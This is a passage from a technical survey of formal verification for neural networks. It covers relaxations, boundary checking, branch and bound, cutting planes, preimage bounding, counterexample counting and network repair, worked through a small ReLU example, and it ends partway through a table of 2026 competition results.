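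With two variables, every relaxation that treats neurons separately fails to find the exact range of even max(x1, x2). This is surprising because the function never falls when an input rises, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there. The obvious network computes it as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

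*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a joint relaxation gives the exact answer for this network. It gives the bound ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so the output is at most 1. The network has only one unstable neuron, so grouping unstable neurons, as k-ReLU does, would not help. The relaxation has to relate that neuron to x2, which reaches the output through a neuron that is always on.

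These negative results are about exact bounds. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds correct to within that error. Such a network may be too large to be practical, and ordinary training isn't designed to find it.

Even methods that constrain neurons jointly can fail to prove a true bound. Mao and colleagues consider an ideal method that computes the smallest convex set for each layer, however many neurons the layer has. In one of their examples, the first layer turns a square of inputs into a triangle with two long spikes, one along each axis. The point (1, 1) lies between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains the shape also contains this point, although no input produces it. The rest of the network computes |u1 −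 1| + |u2 − 1| from the first layer's outputs u1 and u2. The minimum over outputs the first layer can produce is 1, but the value at (1, 1) is 0, so the ideal method can't prove a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a method always relaxes 99% of the layers at once. We can insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged until the two important parts of the network are too far apart for the method to relax together. Mao and colleagues prove that this construction works for any fixed fraction below 100%. A method that relaxes the whole network at once would give exact bounds, but computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

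Every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, can be computed by a ReLU network that the ideal layer-by-layer method bounds exactly. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. Building these layers requires already knowing that range, so the result shows what joint constraints can express but doesn't provide a practical verifier. Verifiers usually deal with the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases.

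### Checking only the boundary

We can also get tighter bounds by analysing fewer inputs. The set-boundary method checks only the boundary of X, which for the running example is the four edges of the square. If every output from the boundary is in Y, the method concludes that the outputs from the interior are too.

Checking only the boundary of the input set doesn't work for every network. The function 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|. On the interval from −1 to 1, its value is 0 at both ends but 1 in the middle. The property y ≤ 0.5 therefore holds on the boundary but fails inside.

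*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to networks that are homeomorphisms, which means they are continuous, never give the same output for two different inputs, and have a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism maps the boundary of X exactly onto the boundary of f(X). But such a network must have as many outputs as inputs, which rules out most classifiers.

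In a later paper, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, replace this with a weaker condition. An open map sends every open set, meaning a set that includes none of its boundary, to another open set. Interior inputs then always give interior outputs, so every point on the boundary of f(X) must come from the boundary of X. A network is an open map if:

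- no layer has more neurons than the layer before it
- every weight matrix has full rank, so that no row is a combination of the others
- the activation function is continuous and always rising or always falling

If Y is convex and contains the boundary of f(X), it contains all of f(X). Because f(X) is bounded, any straight line through an output p in f(X) meets the boundary on both sides of p. Both boundary points are in Y, and p lies between them, so p is in Y too.

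Liang and colleagues require only that Y be simply connected, meaning that we can shrink any loop in Y to a point without leaving Y. This condition is too weak in three or more dimensions. The shell of a hollow ball is simply connected, but a network could map the boundary of X into the shell and the interior into the hole. The usual boxes and polytopes are convex, so this problem doesn't arise with them.

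The running example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because a ReLU is flat below 0. The conclusion still holds if Y is closed and convex. We can replace each ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below 0 and so meets the third condition. If an interior input gave an output outside Y while every boundary input gave one inside, the output outside Y would lie farther in some direction than all the others. With a small enough slope, the same would be true of the leaky network, which the theorem rules out.

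We can therefore decide the test properties from the four edges.

| Edge | z1 | z2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, x1 = 1 | 1 + x2, never negative | 1 − x2, never negative | 2 |
| Top, x2 = 1 | x1 + 1, never negative | x1 − 1, never positive | x1 + 1 |
| Bottom, x2 = −1 | x1 − 1, never positive | x1 + 1, never negative | x1 + 1 |
| Left, x1 = −1 | x2 − 1, never positive | −x2 − 1, never positive | 0 |

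Both neurons are stable on every edge of the square, so linear bounds are exact there. These bounds prove y ≤ 2, and therefore y ≤ 2.5, whereas linear bounds computed over the whole square prove only y ≤ 3.

The method can save a lot of work when a network has few inputs. In the 2022 paper, Liang and colleagues verified a network with two inputs, five tanh neurons and two outputs. With interval bounds, they had to divide the whole input square into 10,000 cells, but dividing its edges into 400 pieces was enough. On a network with ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, they needed 20 pieces instead of 64, and the time fell from 0.74 to 0.06 seconds.

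To confirm that these networks were invertible, they showed that the determinant of the matrix of derivatives is never 0 on X. This proves only that a network is one-to-one near each point, since two distant inputs could still give the same output. But a nonzero determinant also makes the network an open map inside X, so the boundary check is still sound.

If only part of the input region qualifies, we can leave it out and check the rest, as long as the omitted part doesn't touch the boundary of X. In another example from the 2022 paper, this reduced the number of cells from 40,000 to 9,071. The method can also start partway through a network, after the last layer that is wider than the one before. Liang and colleagues did this for a small sigmoid network in the 2023 paper, but it narrowed the two output ranges by only about 5% and 10%.

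The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs and ten divisions of each, X has 100,000 cells. Its boundary has ten faces with 10,000 pieces each, which is also 100,000. The ACAS Xu networks don't meet the conditions because they have five inputs and 50 neurons in their first hidden layer. A network for MNIST images can meet them if its layers never widen, but its input box has 1,568 faces, each with 783 dimensions.

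## What do verifiers do when the first bound is not enough?

They split the problem into cases and bound each case separately. In the running example, linear bounds on the whole square prove only y ≤ 3, but bounding a few cases separately can prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting can take a long time, so a current verifier usually first searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes a bound for the whole input region.

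These faster steps leave many problems unsolved. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on six sets of image-classification problems. With its standard settings, the verifier solved 617 of the 1,072 problems, and 411 of those were valid properties that it could prove only by splitting.

### Searching for a counterexample

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random input in X, calculates how the margin changes with each coordinate, and takes a step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. If the new point is outside X, the attack moves it to the nearest point in X. It keeps stepping this way until it finds a violation or reaches its step limit.

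Suppose we attack y ≤ 1.5 in the running example, starting from (0.2, 0.1). Both neurons are on at that point, so y = 2·x1 and the attack increases x1. With steps of 0.5, it reaches (0.7, 0.1), where y = 1.4, and then (1.2, 0.1), which it moves back to (1, 0.1). The output there is 2, so (1, 0.1) is a counterexample.

The same attack makes no progress from (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there, so small changes to the input leave the output at 0, and the attack has no direction to follow because the gradient is zero. This happens throughout the left quarter of the square, which is one reason to attack from several random starting points.

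### Branch and bound

If the attack fails and the first bound is too loose, the verifier starts a search called branch and bound:

1. Put the whole problem on a list of open cases.
2. If the list is empty, return "valid".
3. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
4. If the bound is at least 0, the property holds in this case, so go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, test any promising input that the calculation produced. If it violates the property, return "invalid".
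6. If it doesn't, split the case in two, add both parts to the list and go back to step 2.

If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown". The worst bound among the cases it has not split is still a valid bound for the whole problem.

One way to split is to pick an unstable neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. The ReLU is affine in each case, so it needs no relaxation. For y ≤ 2.5, the search goes as follows.

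| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on the first neuron |
| First neuron off | h2 ≤ 2 | None, proved |
| First neuron on | z1 + (z2 + 2)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on the second neuron |
| First on, second on | z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | None, proved |
| First on, second off | z1 = x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | None, proved |

Proving the property takes three final cases. The mixed-integer solver needed the same three because it also uses branch and bound, but a verifier built for neural networks can use fast linear bounds instead of solving a linear programme for each case.

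### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also cut the input box into smaller boxes. If we cut the square at x1 = 0, both weighted sums on the left half lie between −2 and 1. This lowers their upper lines, so y is at most 4/3 there. On the right half, the bound is 8/3, which is still above 2.5. Cutting that half at x2 = 0 makes one neuron stable in each quarter and reduces the bound for each quarter to exactly 2.5, so three boxes are enough to prove the property.

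If we cut at x2 = 0 first, we need four boxes, because both halves have a bound of 8/3. The simplest rule in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is to cut the widest side, but here both sides have the same width. Another rule also uses how strongly the current bound depends on each input. The first bound was x1 + 2, which doesn't depend on x2, so this rule would cut x1 first.

Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. It makes no assumptions about the activation function, and a smaller box can tighten the bounds on every neuron at once. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Neuron splitting is usually better for images, because it can concentrate on the neurons that loosen the bound most.

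According to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the competition tool PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, can split inputs on smaller networks and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA, another competition tool, splits both inputs and neurons at the same time.

### Using the split conditions in the bound

After a neuron split, we know the sign of one weighted sum. Ordinary linear bounds use this to replace the ReLU with a line, but they still consider every input in the box, including those that give the wrong sign. This can make the bounds much too loose. In the running example, if both neurons are on, then y = 2·x1, which has a minimum of −2 on the square. But both neurons can be on only if x1 is at least 0, so the true minimum is 0.

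β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, adds the missing conditions to the bound. Since z1 and z2 are both non-negative in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the result:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the exact minimum. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can optimize them by gradient ascent, as it does the lower slopes α.

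The multipliers can also reveal that a case contains no inputs. Suppose we restrict x1 to the range from 0.1 to 1 and want to prove y ≥ 0.1. If both neurons were off, the output would be 0, which would violate the property, and there would be no neuron left to split. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 0.2, so the two sums can't both be negative. If we assume that they are, then for any β ≥ 0

y ≥ β·(z1 + z2) = 2β·x1 ≥ 0.2β

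This bound grows without limit as β increases, so the case must be empty. A multiplier of 0.5 is already enough to prove y ≥ 0.1.

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with earlier verifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. On 100 properties of one network, a method that solved linear programmes took an average of 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN took an average of 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. It examined about 500 times as many cases, since each bound was much faster to compute. On a deeper network, the average time fell from 2,751 to 6 seconds. The earlier method's times came from its own authors, so some of the difference may be due to hardware. β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound many cases at once.

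### When does the search finish?

Neuron splitting on a ReLU network always finishes given enough time, because there are finitely many on-off patterns. Wang and colleagues used this fact to prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete. Completeness depends on using the split conditions and finding the best multipliers. With ordinary linear bounds, the search can get stuck on an empty case like the one above.

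Input splitting has no such guarantee. Like the division into small cells described earlier, it may never finish if the minimum margin is 0, meaning the reachable output set touches the boundary of Y.

The property y ≤ 2 in the running example shows why. Consider a small square box of side s in the corner at (1, 1). The first neuron is always on there, but z2 ranges from −s to s, so the second neuron is unstable however small the box is. The linear bound is

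y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + s/2 ≤ 2 + s/2

Each time we halve the sides, the excess over 2 also halves, but it never reaches 0. Rectangular boxes have the same problem. Neuron splitting, by contrast, proves y ≤ 2 with the same three cases.

A zero margin isn't always a problem, since a single bound proves y ≤ 2 on any box where both neurons are stable.

PyRAT's developers call it complete for ReLU networks in a tool description included in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). If PyRAT split only the inputs, it would not be complete for properties like y ≤ 2.

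Neuron splitting has no such guarantee for sigmoids either, because each part of a split sigmoid is still curved and still needs a relaxation.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A poor early choice of which neuron to split can force the verifier to repeat nearly the same work in both branches. A popular rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses those estimates to make a shortlist, then computes the bounds that each shortlisted split would produce. In Wang and colleagues' test on the first CIFAR-10 network, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

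Davis and colleagues look two splits ahead instead of one, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice does the most harm. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, they score a split by counting how many other neurons become stable in each branch. If the counts are a and b, the score is ab/(a + b + 1). Stabilising five neurons in each branch scores about 2.3, but stabilising nine in one and one in the other scores only about 0.8. This favours balanced splits, which avoid leaving one branch almost as hard as the original problem.

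On one benchmark, Marabou solved 47 problems with lookahead and 30 without it. The gains elsewhere were smaller, and on some MNIST networks it solved slightly fewer with lookahead. Lookahead made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on average on valid problems that needed splitting, but the verifier solved only two more. The extra calculations are worthwhile mainly on hard problems. Lookahead reduced the time for one hard problem from 538 to 66 seconds, but increased it for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

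### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that removes false points from a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. The joint constraint from the previous section, 2·h1 + 2·h2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2, is an example. We can add it to a linear bound with a multiplier, much as β-CROWN adds a split condition. A multiplier of 1/2 gives the earlier bound y ≤ 1 + x1, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting.

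*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, a verifier that accepts cuts relating neurons in any layers. The cuts can also include the on-off variables of the mixed-integer encoding. A standard mixed-integer solver generates the cuts on CPUs, with its own branching switched off, while the verifier runs branch and bound on a GPU. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds per problem. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many properties as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

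A later method, BICCOS, infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. For example, if the verifier has ruled out a counterexample with neurons 1 and 2 both on, it can add the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1, where each variable is 1 when its neuron is on.

### Clipping away solved inputs

A linear bound often proves the property for part of a box even when it fails for the whole box. In the running example, the first bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5. We can therefore discard those inputs and keep only the part where x1 is between 0.5 and 1. Both weighted sums now lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper lines are tighter:

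y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + 0.5) + 0.8·(z2 + 0.5) = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

Two bounds prove the property, with no splitting.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of this idea. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains all the unsolved inputs. Complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary of the unsolved part and uses it to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons, which takes more computation. Split conditions on neurons can provide boundaries too, so clipping also works with neuron splitting.

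The following results are for benchmarks that use input splitting. The times are totals for all the properties that each version verified.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
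| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but on the last benchmark it took 1.8 times as long as no clipping because each case required more work. It helped most on very hard problems. On one large stability problem for a quadrotor drone, it finished in about 29 hours, while the other two versions reached the three-day limit.

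*Clip-and-Verify* also measures how much cuts and clipping help neuron splitting. Each percentage below is the share of test problems that a combination proved robust.

| Test set | β-CROWN | With solver's cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Larger CIFAR-10 network | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
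| oval22 benchmark | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

There is almost nothing left to gain on the MNIST network. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, all the improvements together added only 4.5 percentage points, and 13.5% of the problems were still undecided.

### Learning from conflicts

Branch and bound can waste time by repeatedly ruling out the same combination of neuron states. Suppose the two neurons of the running example belong to a larger network and can't both be off. If the verifier splits on a third neuron first, it may rule out that combination twice, once with the third neuron on and once with it off.

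Solvers for logical formulas avoid such repetition by recording each conflict as a new rule, called a clause. Here the clause would be "neuron 1 is on or neuron 2 is on". Whenever the search turns neuron 1 off, the clause forces neuron 2 on, regardless of the third neuron's state.

In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) brought this technique to NeuralSAT, a verifier that also uses linear bounds. When a search seems stuck, for example after 300 cases or 50 seconds, NeuralSAT restarts with a different order of splits but keeps the clauses. Together, learning and restarting increased the number of problems it verified on one difficult benchmark by 53%.

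Clauses can also carry over to related properties. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) and made some tasks up to 1.9 times faster. One task was to find the largest ε for which an image is locally robust, which requires checking many values of ε. A combination that is impossible for ε = 0.1 is also impossible for ε = 0.05, because the smaller region contains no new inputs. The reverse isn't true, so clauses from a small region can't safely be used on a larger one.

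### Skipping cases

Normally, the verifier computes a new bound after every split. If a case needs ten splits, the first nine bounds are not enough to settle it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* describes a way to skip computing some of these bounds by splitting several neurons at once. The method looks for the verdict boundary, the point on each path through the search where the bound first becomes good enough.

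The lower bound on the margin usually rises as the verifier adds splits, so the method estimates how many splits it will need. Suppose the bound is −6 at the start and −4 after two splits. If it keeps rising by 1 per split, it will reach 0 after six, so the verifier goes straight to six splits without computing the bounds in between. If six splits are enough, it checks whether fewer would also have been enough. It must then search the branches it passed on the way, so that no inputs are left unchecked.

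The bound can fall after a split, because α,β-CROWN chooses new slopes for each case. The share of paths on which it never fell was at least 97% for four of the five networks tested, but only 72% for the fifth.

Across 500 problems, the method reduced average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case, it took 16.7% longer because it jumped too far and had to go back. These tests ran on CPUs, so the savings could differ on a GPU.

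The method proved 373 properties and refuted 12. Oliva, a tool that orders its search to find counterexamples sooner, proved 284 of the same properties but refuted 44.

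## What can be learned from an invalid property?

A counterexample proves that a property is invalid, but it doesn't show how much of the input region fails. In the SAT ReLU benchmark, violations can occur only at isolated corners of the input box. By contrast, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-input toy network that violates its property at 8,951 of the 10,201 points on a grid, or about 88%. In both cases, a verifier returns "invalid" and one counterexample.

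We need the whole set of counterexamples to tell these cases apart. The counterexamples are the inputs in X outside the preimage of Y, so describing them also describes the preimage within X, and vice versa.

### Finding every counterexample

The exact star method gives the whole set of inputs that violate the property, because the coefficients that lead to unsafe outputs also identify the inputs that produce them. For y ≤ 1.5 in the running example, the three stars that reach the unsafe set give these polytopes.

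| Part of the square | Counterexamples | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Right | x1 > 0.75, between the two diagonals | 7/16 |
| Top | Triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) | 1/16 |
| Bottom | Triangle with corners (0.5, −1), (1, −1) and (0.75, −0.75) | 1/16 |

The total is 9/16. The square has an area of 4, so the property fails on 9/64 of it, or about 14%.

Computing the exact reachable set takes most of the time. Tran and colleagues built the counterexample set for the ACAS Xu network in one second, but computing the reachable set first took about 31 seconds on 90 processor cores. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) warn in *NNV3*, the paper on the current version of the same tool, that this computation can become intractable for large networks.

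### Bounding the counterexamples from outside

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute a region that contains every counterexample and possibly some other inputs. With their method, INVPROP, they assume that the output is unsafe and derive what this implies about the input.

In the running example, the linear bound on the whole square is y ≤ x1 + 2. If y is above 1.5, x1 must therefore be above −0.5. Both weighted sums are then at least −1.5 instead of −2, which tightens the upper lines:

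y ≤ (8·x1 + 12)/7

Now y > 1.5 requires x1 to be above about −0.19. Further rounds raise this lower bound to 0.01, then to 0.13, and eventually bring it close to 1/3. The actual counterexamples begin just beyond x1 = 0.5, so some error remains, and removing it requires splitting.

Convexity also limits how closely the result can fit the set of counterexamples. The set has a notch in its left side, and the smallest convex region containing the set is the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1. This strip covers 25% of the square, although the property fails on only 14%. Splitting the input region lets INVPROP return a union of convex pieces instead.

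In a deeper network, INVPROP repeatedly tightens the bounds on neurons in every layer, since the assumption about the output can restrict all of them. The computation this takes grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas the computation for ordinary bound propagation grows linearly.

Kotha and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator, a simple control problem in which a neural controller changes an object's position and velocity. They combined the controller and the physics into a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 neurons, and chained ten copies to represent ten time steps. They asked which states lead to an obstacle ten steps later.

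| Method | Volume relative to the true set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP, an earlier method | 4,021 times | 42.9 s |
| INVPROP | 1.46 times | 17.9 s |

The volumes are estimates from one million samples, but the guarantee that INVPROP's region contains every such state doesn't depend on sampling.

An outer bound on the inputs that produce unsafe outputs can also prove a property valid. If the bound is empty, there is no counterexample. On 116 difficult object-detection problems, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 properties. With INVPROP added, it also proved six that had previously timed out.

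### Bounding from both sides

An inner bound is a region in which every input is a counterexample. In the running example, each ReLU's output is at least its weighted sum, so y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Every input with x1 above 0.75 therefore violates y ≤ 1.5. This strip covers 12.5% of the square and contains every counterexample except those in the two small triangles beside its ends.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes inner and outer bounds on the preimage of any output polytope. Like a branch-and-bound verifier, it splits the input region or the neurons and computes linear bounds in each part. But it chooses the slopes of those bounds to make the inner region as large, or the outer region as small, as possible, rather than to improve the worst-case output. It works first on the parts where the estimated error in volume is largest, and it returns a set of non-overlapping polytopes.

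One experiment used a controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For one input region, α,β-CROWN reported that the property was invalid. In 3.6 seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes in which the property always holds. Together, they cover about 94.9% of the inputs that satisfy the property, but a smaller share of the whole input region, which also contains the counterexamples.

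PREMAP can be much faster than an exact method if we accept an incomplete description of the preimage. On nine aircraft collision avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, an exact method took an average of 6,363 seconds and produced 131 polytopes. PREMAP took 10.8 seconds and used 15 polytopes to cover about 91% of the same preimage.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. They let an attacker recolour a small patch of a traffic-sign image in any way and looked for the recolourings that leave the class unchanged. Within ten minutes, their version, PREMAP2, covered at least 90% of these recolourings in 70% of the test cases, while the original did so in 36%. Both tools prove that their inner polytopes are safe but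 estimate coverage by sampling. PREMAP2 can also report confidence intervals for these estimates.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, replace proof with a probabilistic guarantee for the regions. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on sampled inputs to find boxes where the output seems to have a chosen property. It then tests each box with more random samples and keeps the box only if every sample passes. If fewer than 99% of the inputs in a box have the property, the box has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 independent tests. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many input variables the network has. An accepted box may still contain inputs that lack the property.

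### Measuring how much of the region fails

Counting the counterexamples is probably harder than finding one. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved that counting them on a grid of inputs is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in it.

Their proof relies on a translation of 3-SAT in which each satisfying choice of true and false values corresponds to one counterexample. They took this translation from Katz and colleagues' original paper, which contained an error that Sälzer and Lange later corrected. The corrected version gives the required one-to-one correspondence, so the result still holds.

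An exact counter can repeatedly split the input box. It uses a verifier to check whether each part contains any input that violates the property and any that satisfies it. If a part contains both, the counter splits it again. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, counting took more than three hours when the network had two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours when it had five.

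Marzari and colleagues therefore introduced CountingProVe, which estimates a lower limit on the violation rate:

1. Sample some counterexamples and split the box so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random, and repeat until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly.
3. Scale the count up to the whole region, doubling it for each split, and reduce the result slightly as a safety margin.
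4. Repeat the whole process, and return the smallest estimate.

The answer is too high only if every repetition gives an estimate that is too high. With 350 repetitions and the chosen margin, the probability of this is below 1%. Counting the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit in the same way.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe estimated that property 2 fails on between 2.35% and 5.22% of the input region. The estimate took four hours, while the exact counter timed out after 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such counts to select the safest of several faulty networks. But the intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in their main results all overlap, so they don't show which one has the lowest violation rate.

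We can also find limits on the violation rate that are certain to hold. In the running example, every input with x1 ≤ 0.5 satisfies y ≤ 1.5, and every input with x1 > 0.75 violates it, so the violation rate is between 12.5% and 25%. In the strip where 0.5 < x1 ≤ 0.75, the inputs with x2 from −0.75 to 0.75 also satisfy the property, which reduces the upper limit to about 15.6%. More splits would bring both limits closer to 9/64, or about 14.1%.

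*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents a tool that automates this kind of refinement and allows some inputs to be more likely than others. In an ACAS Xu robustness study, the tool took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes. The input distribution matters because a region's share of the volume equals its probability only when all inputs are equally likely. If x1 rarely exceeded 0.5 in practice, the probability of violating y ≤ 1.5 would be much lower than 14%.

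### Weakening the property

When a property is invalid, we can try to prove a weaker one. In the running example, we could raise the limit from 1.5 to 2, or keep the limit and restrict the inputs to x1 ≤ 0.5. The second option gives the largest box on which y ≤ 1.5 is valid. It keeps 75% of the square but excludes about another 11% that also satisfies the property. A union of polytopes could include all of these inputs, but it would be more complicated to describe.

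A smaller region is useful only if something else handles the excluded inputs. For example, a system could check whether x1 ≤ 0.5 and switch to a backup controller otherwise. The check has to exclude an outer bound on the counterexamples, because excluding only the inner bound x1 > 0.75 would let through the violations in the two small triangles.

For local robustness, we usually shrink the region evenly around one input and look for the largest radius at which the property is valid. Around (0, 0) in the running example, y ≤ 1.5 is valid for changes of up to 0.75 in each input. In general, we can find the radius by bisection. If the verifier sometimes returns "unknown", the search may stop at too small a radius, so the result is a lower bound on the true radius.

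Tran and colleagues compared these limits for an image of the digit 1. On the 140-neuron network where their exact method reached 0.0058 per pixel, zonotopes and linear bounds both reached 0.0046, and approximate stars, which use the triangle relaxation, reached 0.0048. The true radius is therefore at least 20% larger than any approximate method could prove.

Another option is to require the property for only a given share of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues used PREMAP to check that a lunar lander's controller fires its main engine on at least 90% of the inputs in a region where the lander is descending rapidly. This took 120 polytopes and about seven minutes. The controller may still fail on up to 10% of the region, but the polytopes show where it is known to fire the engine.

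### Changing the network

We can instead keep the property and repair the network. A provable repair chooses new weights that are guaranteed to satisfy the property. This is easiest if we change only the output layer, because the on-off patterns of the neurons then stay the same.

In the running example, let the output be y = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b, where the original network has w1 = w2 = 1 and b = 0. The possible pairs (h1, h2) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). An affine function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so y ≤ 1.5 is valid exactly when

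b ≤ 1.5, 2·w1 + b ≤ 1.5 and 2·w2 + b ≤ 1.5

These conditions are linear in the weights, so a linear programme can find the smallest change that meets them. If we measure a change by adding up the sizes of the adjustments, the smallest total is 0.5. The first two repairs below achieve this total, and the third adds a neuron instead.

| Repair | Where y ≤ 1.5 is guaranteed | Effect on other inputs |
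|---|---|---|
| Reduce w1 and w2 to 0.75 | The whole square | The output at (0.5, 0) falls from 1 to 0.75 |
| Reduce b to −0.5 | The whole square | The output at (−1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.5 |
| Replace y with y − ReLU(y − 1.5) | Every input, even outside the square | None where y was already at most 1.5 |

The second repair makes the previously valid property y ≥ 0 invalid. The first keeps y ≥ 0 valid but breaks another property, that y ≥ 1 whenever x1 ≥ 0.5. We can preserve such properties by adding them to the linear programme as constraints, but only if someone has written them down.

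The third repair changes only the outputs that violate the property, but it replaces all of them with 1.5. The property permits that value, though it is not necessarily correct. The same problem is more serious for ACAS Xu, where property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" without specifying which of the other four advisories the system should issue.

Larger networks are harder to repair this way. The linear programme needs a description of everything the last hidden layer can output, which may be as hard to compute as the exact reachable set. An over-approximation is enough for the guarantee, but it may force larger changes than necessary. Changing an earlier layer also moves the boundaries between on-off patterns, so the conditions are no longer linear.

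Retraining on counterexamples avoids these calculations but does not by itself guarantee that the property will hold. Suppose we retrain only the two output weights of the running example on the counterexample (1, 1), aiming for an output of 1.5. The second neuron outputs 0 there, so training changes only w1, which falls to 0.75. The output at (1, 1) is now correct, but the output at (1, −1) is still 2. Including that input in training would have fixed the problem, which is one reason to look for the whole set of counterexamples. Tran et al. and Marzari et al. both suggest training on such sets, but neither group tested this.

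Some methods alternate between verification and retraining until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. The final proof is as strong as any other, but training can satisfy the property in an unhelpful way, as when Yang and colleagues' sets of safe states disappeared. Retraining can also break properties that were valid before. A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed, so we have to check every property again after each change.

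## How large a network can be verified today?

There is no single size limit. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). But it settled only 123 of 200 problems on two transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools from 11 teams on cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the tools used a machine with a 24 GB GPU. The main track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems in total. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds per problem for a small sentence classifier to an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

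The table compares the top four tools with SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant.

| Tool | Valid | Invalid | Total settled | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 94% |
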